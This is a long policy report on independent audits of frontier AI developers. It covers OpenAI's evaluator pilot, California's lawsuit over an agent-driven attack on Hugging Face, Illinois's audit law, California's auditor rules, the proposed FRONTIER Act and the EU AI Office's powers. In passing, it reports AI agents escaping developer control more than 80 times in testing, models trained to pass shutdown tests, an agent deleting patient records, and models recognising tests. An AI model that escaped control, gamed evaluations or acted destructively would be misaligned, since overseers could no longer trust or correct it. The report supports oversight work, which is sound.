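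That is a good argument for not giving every assessor full access. A team checking whether one set of tests has gaps doesn't need the company's whole Slack archive, and each extra person with broad access is another possible leak. OpenAI has also done more than promise access, since Apollo and METR can examine unreleased models and training records that the public never sees. But OpenAI says it wants assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", and approved claims and approved staff are a poor way to do that, because the company can only list topics it has already thought of.

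Apollo has called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers OpenAI's permission to explain the terms publicly essential to the deal. But Apollo says a truly independent evaluation requires the same access an employee has, including to data, logs and documents that a developer might prefer to hide. For example, training data can show whether a company trained a model specifically to pass a test of whether it resists shutdown. Without that data, an evaluator might mistake the results of such training for good behaviour.

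It is too early to say whether the programme will become what Altman promised. OpenAI has given no date for a second phase and no list of what it would add. The clearest sign of progress would be an assessor that could choose its own questions and speak to staff without notifying the company.

### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced the agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation.

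CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) traces the figure to OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

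Bonta's complaint also draws on findings that OpenAI had published, which could make other developers warier of inviting investigators in, as Wijk and colleagues feared. But not publishing them might not have protected OpenAI, because Bonta also accuses it of a lack of transparency. His office had served it with an investigative subpoena in October, a legal demand for information that none of the four assessors can make.

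## Illinois: a yearly audit required by law

Anthropic and OpenAI chose whether to give outsiders access and on what terms, but from 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. No other US state requires such an audit. But each company will still choose its auditor and will have written most of the rules the auditor checks it against.

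### Which companies it covers, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and any other major changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a safety framework and an audit. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. A start-up with a very capable model but few customers would therefore not need an audit.

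Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing a yearly statement of their owners and contacts with the state. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days to retain an auditor. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would become a large developer on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor by about 1 April. The Act gives no grace period for publishing the framework.

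The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. An auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine, since the framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty. The first reports may therefore not appear until well into 2028 or later.

### Hiring the auditor and opening the files

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have shown that it can do the work competently, including by having employed or contracted technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify if it had already worked with such experts. Illinois keeps no register of approved auditors.

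These rules are looser than those Brundage and colleagues proposed. The Act doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting to the developer or earning most of its income from that developer, or stop its staff from taking jobs there, although general auditing standards may restrict some of this. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in its report. A developer that dislikes the report can hire a different auditor the following year.

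The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but auditors of frontier models don't yet, so the auditor will have to decide how much evidence is enough. It could take most of the company's answers on trust, as at AAL-1, or gather its own evidence, as at AAL-2. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so readers should be able to tell which approach the auditor took.

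The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The Act mentions only materials and doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to the auditor. The Act protects safety staff who tell the state, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues about a violation or a serious danger, but the auditor is not on that list. Other Illinois law may protect an engineer who tells the auditor about a skipped test, but after the dismissals at OpenAI she might want a clearer assurance.

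### What the auditor checks

Law firms disagree about the scope of the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* say it covers compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says it covers only compliance with the section on safety frameworks.

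The text supports DLA Piper's reading. It calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which is Section 10. The same subsection entitles the auditor to unredacted versions of documents published under "this Act", so the drafters used the two terms for different things.

Section 10 is still broader than its title, "Frontier AI framework". It requires a large developer to:

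- publish a framework covering ten topics, such as danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use, and comply with it
- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
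- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework
- redact published documents only where necessary, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can

The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section of the law, as are the whistleblower rules, so a company could report an incident a month late and still get a clean audit, unless its own framework promised to report on time.

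Because the Act bans misleading statements, the audit covers more than the framework. If a company's public account of catastrophic risk were more reassuring than its private one, as METR found with Anthropic's account of its research speed, an Illinois auditor would have to consider whether the public one was misleading. The Act allows the company to argue in its defence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

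The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover emotional dependence on chatbots, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine, or fraud in which a person directs the model at every step.

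### The report, the redactions and the penalties

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If the auditor finds material deviations, the report must describe them, explain why they happened and include any recommendations for better compliance. It must also assess in detail the developer's internal controls (the procedures that make sure staff follow the rules), including whether the senior people responsible have enough power to do their jobs. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

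Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency.

State officials therefore receive no more of the report than the public does. DLA Piper points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. The company must keep that version for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because they exempted these copies from public-records requests. For example, the attorney general might demand one during an investigation.

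The auditor has no say in the redactions and may be bound by confidentiality, so if the company removed the most important finding, the auditor might be unable to tell anyone. METR's staff at Anthropic can at least object to a redaction in public. The next year's Illinois auditor could examine the earlier redactions, because Section 10 limits them, but the company would redact that report too.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations, which include failing to have an audit, publishing a false statement and breaking the company's own framework. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue. A bad audit report may do more damage than the fine, because it can affect customers and investors and, as Cooley warns, its findings could be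 used in regulatory investigations and lawsuits. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

### One promise under audit

The Act requires each framework to describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally". For example, a company could commit to having its safety committee read a new model's dangerous-capability test results and approve its use in writing before more than 100 employees use it.

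The auditor would start by identifying which models passed 100 users during the year. It should use access logs and computing records rather than the safety committee's own list, because a model that skipped the review would probably be missing from that list. It would then look for each model's written approval and compare the approval date with the day the 101st employee gained access. It would also check that the committee had test results for the right version of the model. To test the internal controls, it would ask whether an engineer could open a model to the whole company without approval.

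In a hypothetical case, six of a company's models passed 100 users. The committee approved four of them on time and has the records to show it. It also approved the fifth on time, but the document was filed a week late. The sixth was the company's most capable model, and 400 engineers had already been using it for 19 days when the committee met, because a manager wanted to meet a deadline.

The Act doesn't define a material deviation. In financial auditing, an error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. By that standard, the late filing is trivial, but the 19 days are material because the review was meant to catch dangers before staff used the model widely. The auditor would report the lapse and the manager's reason, and might recommend software that blocks access until the committee approves. The auditor would also have to decide whether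 a company that kept its promise for five models out of six had "substantially complied", and two competent auditors could disagree. Whatever the auditor decides, the attorney general could seek a penalty, because the company broke its own framework.

Suppose a competitor's framework promises only to "consider risks, as appropriate, before significant internal deployment" and doesn't define "significant". In practice, a product manager writes half a page about each model, and nobody runs any tests. The auditor asks for the notes and finds that one was written on time for every model, so the competitor passes on this promise.

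The auditor could object if the framework left out one of the ten required topics. But the Act requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and sets no minimum standard for the approach. The auditor's recommendations are also meant to improve compliance with the promises, not to make them stricter. The more careful company's lawyers may well suggest a vaguer promise for next year, because the company now has a public record of a material deviation and its competitor does not.

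### Honesty and adequacy

An audit against a company's own rules tests whether the company is honest and disciplined, not whether its safety work is adequate. METR went further when it questioned Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence. If Anthropic's framework had called for such a survey, an Illinois auditor could have reported no deviation after confirming that the company carried it out.

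Vague promises are a related problem, because the auditor may not be able to tell whether the company kept them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes one framework's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", a promise the company keeps even if it consults nobody. The centre calls the Illinois audit real but modest accountability, and wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks.

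There is a good case for starting with the modest version. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency should come first because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Once every large developer has to publish its framework, anyone can compare the promises. Audits make the comparison meaningful, because without them a strict promise that a company ignores may look better than a modest one it keeps. In the example, a customer could see that one company requires test results and written approval and the other requires neither. A company that weakened its promise after a bad audit would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

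This works best when the promises are specific and obviously different. It works less well when, for example, companies set the level of biological capability at which they will add safeguards, because most readers can't judge whether that threshold is too high and specialists may disagree. Customers may also not care, since the victims of a catastrophe could be people who never bought the product. Exposing a weak promise makes a company safer only if someone with influence over the company objects, such as a large customer, an insurer or a legislature, and the Act does not require any of them to respond.

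The limited scope does make the audit easier to carry out. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or settled safety standards. The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that demand for audits will help create the expertise. It also points out that the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. But the Act doesn't specify who should write the audit methods, and the centre suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance.

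### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California and New York already have similar laws, but neither requires an independent audit of whether developers follow their frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on 29 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists its main duties: large developers must publish a framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. They must also explain how they use third parties to assess risks, but they can decide how much outside testing to have. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. In both states, the attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its framework.

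California came close to requiring audits twice. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party audit, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers would have been judged on whether their safeguards were adequate. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that regulation should be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

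SB 53 began as a narrower bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes an amendment requiring yearly audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. By September the legislature had removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee listed both among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Illinois audit will start two years earlier than California's would have.

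New York also dropped an audit requirement from its bill. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, the version the legislature approved required third-party audits, banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. The NYU centre reports that the audit clause disappeared during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, also complains that technology companies spent millions of dollars on lobbying. These accounts come from supporters of audits, but the California committee's record also attributes the removal of that state's audit clause to opposition. The Illinois bill passed more easily, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI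 endorsed it, although the trade groups still opposed it.

Gounardes has since tried to restore the outside check. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require a yearly report from a "third party verifier" on whether a large developer had complied with its framework. The verifier would also identify parts of the framework that needed more clarity or detail, check whether the company's redactions were lawful, and flag public statements that conflicted with its findings. State officials could inspect the full report on request, and from 2029 only accredited verifiers could prepare the reports.

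| | Illinois | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | New York's proposed verification law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Yearly audit from 2028 | None required | None required | Yearly verification |
| What it covers | Section 10, including the company's framework | Not applicable | Not applicable | The framework, its clarity, redactions and public statements |
| Who publishes the findings | The company | Not applicable | Not applicable | The verifier publishes a summary |
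| State access to the full report | No explicit right | Not applicable | Not applicable | On request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York proposal would handle the competitor in the example better, because a verifier could report that "as appropriate" and "significant" were too vague to check, and would write the public summary itself. But a clear promise to have a product manager write half a page would still pass.

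The Senate bill went to the Committee on Internet and Technology in May 2026. An identical Assembly bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), went to the Committee on Science and Technology in July. Neither appears to have become law. Tam's November overview of American requirements, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, mentions yearly state audits only in Illinois. Congress may also limit what New York can do. One federal bill would bar new state auditing duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), though one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

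## California's auditor rules and the United States federal proposals

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors and let California recognise the more expert ones. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois, by contrast, will require an audit but keeps no register of qualified auditors. The main bill in Congress would both license private reviewers and require the largest developers to use them.

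### California's register of auditors

The first law, AB 1405, applies to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The rule applies to all kinds of AI, so it could affect auditors of hiring software as well as those of frontier models.

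To register, an auditor mostly has to disclose information to the agency. A law firm's guide to the two laws lists what the auditor must provide, including the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and its standard procedure (Mondaq, 2026). Nothing on the list would show whether the auditor had ever tested a frontier model. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the attorney general.

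The rules on independence are firmer. An auditor can't review its own earlier work or take on a company if a financial or business tie is likely to impair its objectivity. It also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months. A developer's former head of monitoring, for example, couldn't audit that monitoring for a year after leaving the role.

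The law is less strict about auditors going to work for a developer than about moves in the other direction. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company while working on the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. The digest of the final law mentions only the ban during the audit, so an auditor could apparently sign a lenient report and apply for a job with the developer the next day.

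Each report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and remedies for any deficiencies. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the digest includes no duty to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules in place of some of these requirements.

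The agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost it between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was concerned about that version because it thought the auditing industry was still developing and audits were expensive, according to a California Assembly analysis.

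It is unclear how much third-party evaluation of frontier models will count as a covered audit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an audit of their controls for doing so would seem to qualify. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports probably would not, because METR judged whether an argument about risk was sound, not whether Anthropic had complied with California law. Developers may therefore be able to keep using unregistered evaluators for work that much of the public would call an audit.

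### State recognition and what it is worth in court

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government recognises as qualified to check AI developers. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result.

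The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account matters such as poor record-keeping, misstatements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Every IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but these reports don't have to include what it found at any developer. To develop its standards, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

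SB 813 states that no company has to engage an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate AI in California. Its one incentive for an audit applies in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Suppose a hospital sues a developer because an AI agent deleted patient records. The developer could cite a recognised audit it had paid for as evidence that it took reasonable care. But the hospital's lawyers might obtain the audit report and show that the developer never installed a safeguard the auditor had recommended. The law doesn't specify which side an audit should help. Mondaq calls the meaning of the phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

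An early draft seems to have offered developers more. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, it would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and certification might have protected developers from liability. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. The final wording reduces this incentive, but it also gives careful companies less reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

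### The September order and the November recommendations

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the agency's deadlines forward. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027 as the new date for key work on the register, 13 months earlier than the law required. Auditors can still work without registering until 2029.

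According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the order also asked officials and outside experts to consider stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside developers' laboratories, having IVOs verify the safety documents that developers file with the state, and requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch". CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

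The recommendations Newsom published on 18 November would make California's voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or lacked expertise. The panel also wants California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose who examines them.

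None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", in a statement quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but the quoted words don't mention auditors. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward.

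### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026 that resembles what the California panel later recommended. The text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Illinois does, and then sorts developers by money:

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
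|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Yearly audit, and continuing assessment by an IVO |
| What the reviewer judges | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

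The checks would apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on training but had no revenue, either directly or through an affiliate, would therefore be exempt from both kinds of check, even though it could be running a very dangerous model internally. The Department of Commerce, which would administer the scheme, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This restriction is strange because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

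The proposed yearly audit is much like the Illinois one, with two improvements. The auditor would have a right to interview staff and examine systems as well as documents. Federal officials would also set minimum requirements for every framework, which could rule out promises only to "consider" risks "as appropriate".

#### What an IVO would decide

The second check addresses the main complaint about Illinois's approach, that an auditor there can't say whether a company's promises are good enough. An IVO would have to judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

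Read literally, this standard could permit models with a small chance of causing catastrophic damage. If an IVO estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cyberattack causing $500 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $500 million. A model likely to bring $5 billion of benefits would pass, since its benefits would be ten times the expected loss. An IVO might reasonably refuse to reason this way, since the victims may not share in the benefits and nobody can estimate such probabilities well. Federal regulations would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, but two competent IVOs could still reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

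To get a licence, an IVO would submit its proposed tests and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on certain findings, such as that technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete or that a model it had verified had inadequate safeguards. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had failed to act.

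The IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days of discovering that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. It would have timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those concerning internal use of models. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on access in its report.

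#### From a finding to a repair

If an IVO discovers that a developer's monitor misses a third of the company's internal agents, it sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so officials see the finding before the company can negotiate over it. Within 14 days, the company must tell the IVO what it will do. If the company replies that it will extend the monitor next year, the IVO has seven days to give an opinion, which might be that next year is too late.

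Within 30 days, the company must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. If a federal official, or a state attorney general who has opted in, thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary can read the full text and rule on the redactions. Officials can also demand the unredacted report and supporting evidence at any time. Illinois does not explicitly give its officials this right.

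The bill contains no direct penalty for leaving the monitor unchanged. A company could face penalties of up to $1 million for each day it refused to hire an IVO, denied it access or withheld a required report. The regulations, which must specify when corrective action is mandatory, would determine whether the company also had to carry out a recommendation.

The government's strongest power is for emergencies. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. Violating the order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. The gap in the monitor is serious, but it might well not count as an imminent catastrophic risk.

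#### State laws and the bill's progress

The bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). California's two September laws might partly survive, because AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors and SB 813 is voluntary, but the panel's proposal for compulsory verification would not. States could still regulate how deployers use AI.

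The bill could leave a gap between state and federal oversight. It sets no later date for displacing state duties, so if it had become law in January 2027, those duties would have lapsed at once. Compulsory federal audits could hardly have begun before the second half of 2028, because officials would have had 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have had a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO.

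The bill, H.R. 9925, started with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-September it was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the wider package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that the idea of outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates.

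### The White House Accord

While Congress considered the bill, the White House settled for a promise. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
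2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This is a sensible design. The second layer is close to the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues recommend, and the fourth gives the auditor someone to report to if managers want to release the model despite the auditor's concerns. But the Accord sets no technical standard, names no auditor and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire a consultant for a short review, keep the report private and still claim to have met its commitment.

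Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, carries no penalty and assigns no agency to check compliance. It says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. For now, its main visible effect is that Anthropic and OpenAI cite it when describing their programmes for outside evaluators.

In a separate inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can demand developers' documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. No evaluator working under the Accord can do this. However, the FTC usually considers whether a company has deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. It could pursue a developer for claiming to have run a test that never took place, but would have more difficulty pursuing one that ran a poor test and described it honestly.

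### Can private verifiers do a regulator's job?

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, is its main advocate and has promoted it in several states and in Congress. Fathom (2026) argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so a government that writes detailed rules will always be enforcing old ones. It would rather have the government set the goal and license competing verifiers, which could improve their methods and would lose their licences if their work failed in practice.

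When a federal agency changes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft, take comments and respond to them, which can take many months. If models learn to recognise a standard test, a private verifier that has planned for such changes could replace the test much sooner. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can recruit enough specialists, and a private verifier could offer salaries closer to what developers pay.

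Competition among verifiers may not improve their work. In most markets it improves quality because buyers want a better product. Here the buyer is the developer, which may look for a lenient verifier, and the people a careless verifier would endanger have no say in the choice. The best evidence for this concern comes from someone in the field, Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. A firm that, unlike METR, relied on fees from a few very large developers would presumably feel more pressure.

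The FRONTIER Act would make leniency risky for the verifier. An IVO that passes a badly controlled model could lose its whole business, and the Under Secretary could order a second assessment to check its findings. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would also report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. An IVO could not protect itself with a long list of vague warnings, because the bill requires it to have recommended remedies that would have worked.

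Revoking a verifier's licence still depends on someone discovering its mistake. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep a clean record for years. Smaller failures such as the attack on Hugging Face provide more frequent evidence, and the bill requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model. But officials would need enough expertise to tell whether the verifier should have foreseen the failure. A government needs fewer specialists under the IVO model because it can examine a few verifiers instead of every model, but it still needs some. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs could replace the one they removed.

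Critics also fear that legal protection will come before anyone knows whether verifiers are competent. California has largely avoided this, because an audit has no special standing in court until the agency identifies standards, and even then it isn't conclusive. The FRONTIER Act would give more protection, but to the verifier rather than the developer. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless someone proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity would cover even a new IVO's first assessment, before it had a track record.

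Some immunity may be necessary, since few firms would risk a multibillion-dollar claim for an audit fee. But people harmed by an IVO that was only careless could not sue it, so its main risk would be losing its licence. That is hard to reconcile with Fathom's promise of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Capping damages for negligence, rather than granting immunity, would give verifiers more reason to be careful.

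Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. In the example of the incomplete monitor, officials could then order the company to extend the monitor this month. This would make an IVO's recommendations matter more, but it would also give developers more reason to prefer an IVO that made few of them.

The California panel's idea of having officials assign evaluations addresses that incentive more directly. Developers could still pay and private specialists could still do the work, but a verifier would gain nothing by pleasing the company it examined. Officials would need to match each job to a team with the right skills, since an expert in cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons. This looks manageable, because the FRONTIER Act already lets an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible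 for the result. As introduced, however, the bill lets the developer choose its IVO.

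## The European Union: what a regulator can demand to see

The FRONTIER Act would give American officials powers over frontier developers that the European Commission already has. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to order a developer to hand over documents, open a model to examination, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can do this without the developer's consent or a private auditor's report. The powers come from the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office.

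The Act calls developers "providers". Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce dangers such as biological attacks and loss of control. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* describes systemic-risk models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the Illinois threshold, so the EU covers more models.

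These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training summary, which was already mandatory (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

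### From a question to a recall

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives novices no more help with a biological weapon than a search engine does, and the AI Office doubts the claim.

Under Article 91, the Office can demand test results and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The reply might reveal that outside testers had only an early version of the model, as they did with GPT-4.

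The next step is to test the model itself. *Article 92* allows this if the information already gathered is not enough to assess compliance, as would be the case here. It also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

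If the experts find that the model helps novices, the Commission can use Article 93 to require safeguards. In the most extreme case, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a less severe option borrowed from competition law. The developer offers a remedy, such as a stronger filter, and the Commission makes it legally binding and takes no further action.

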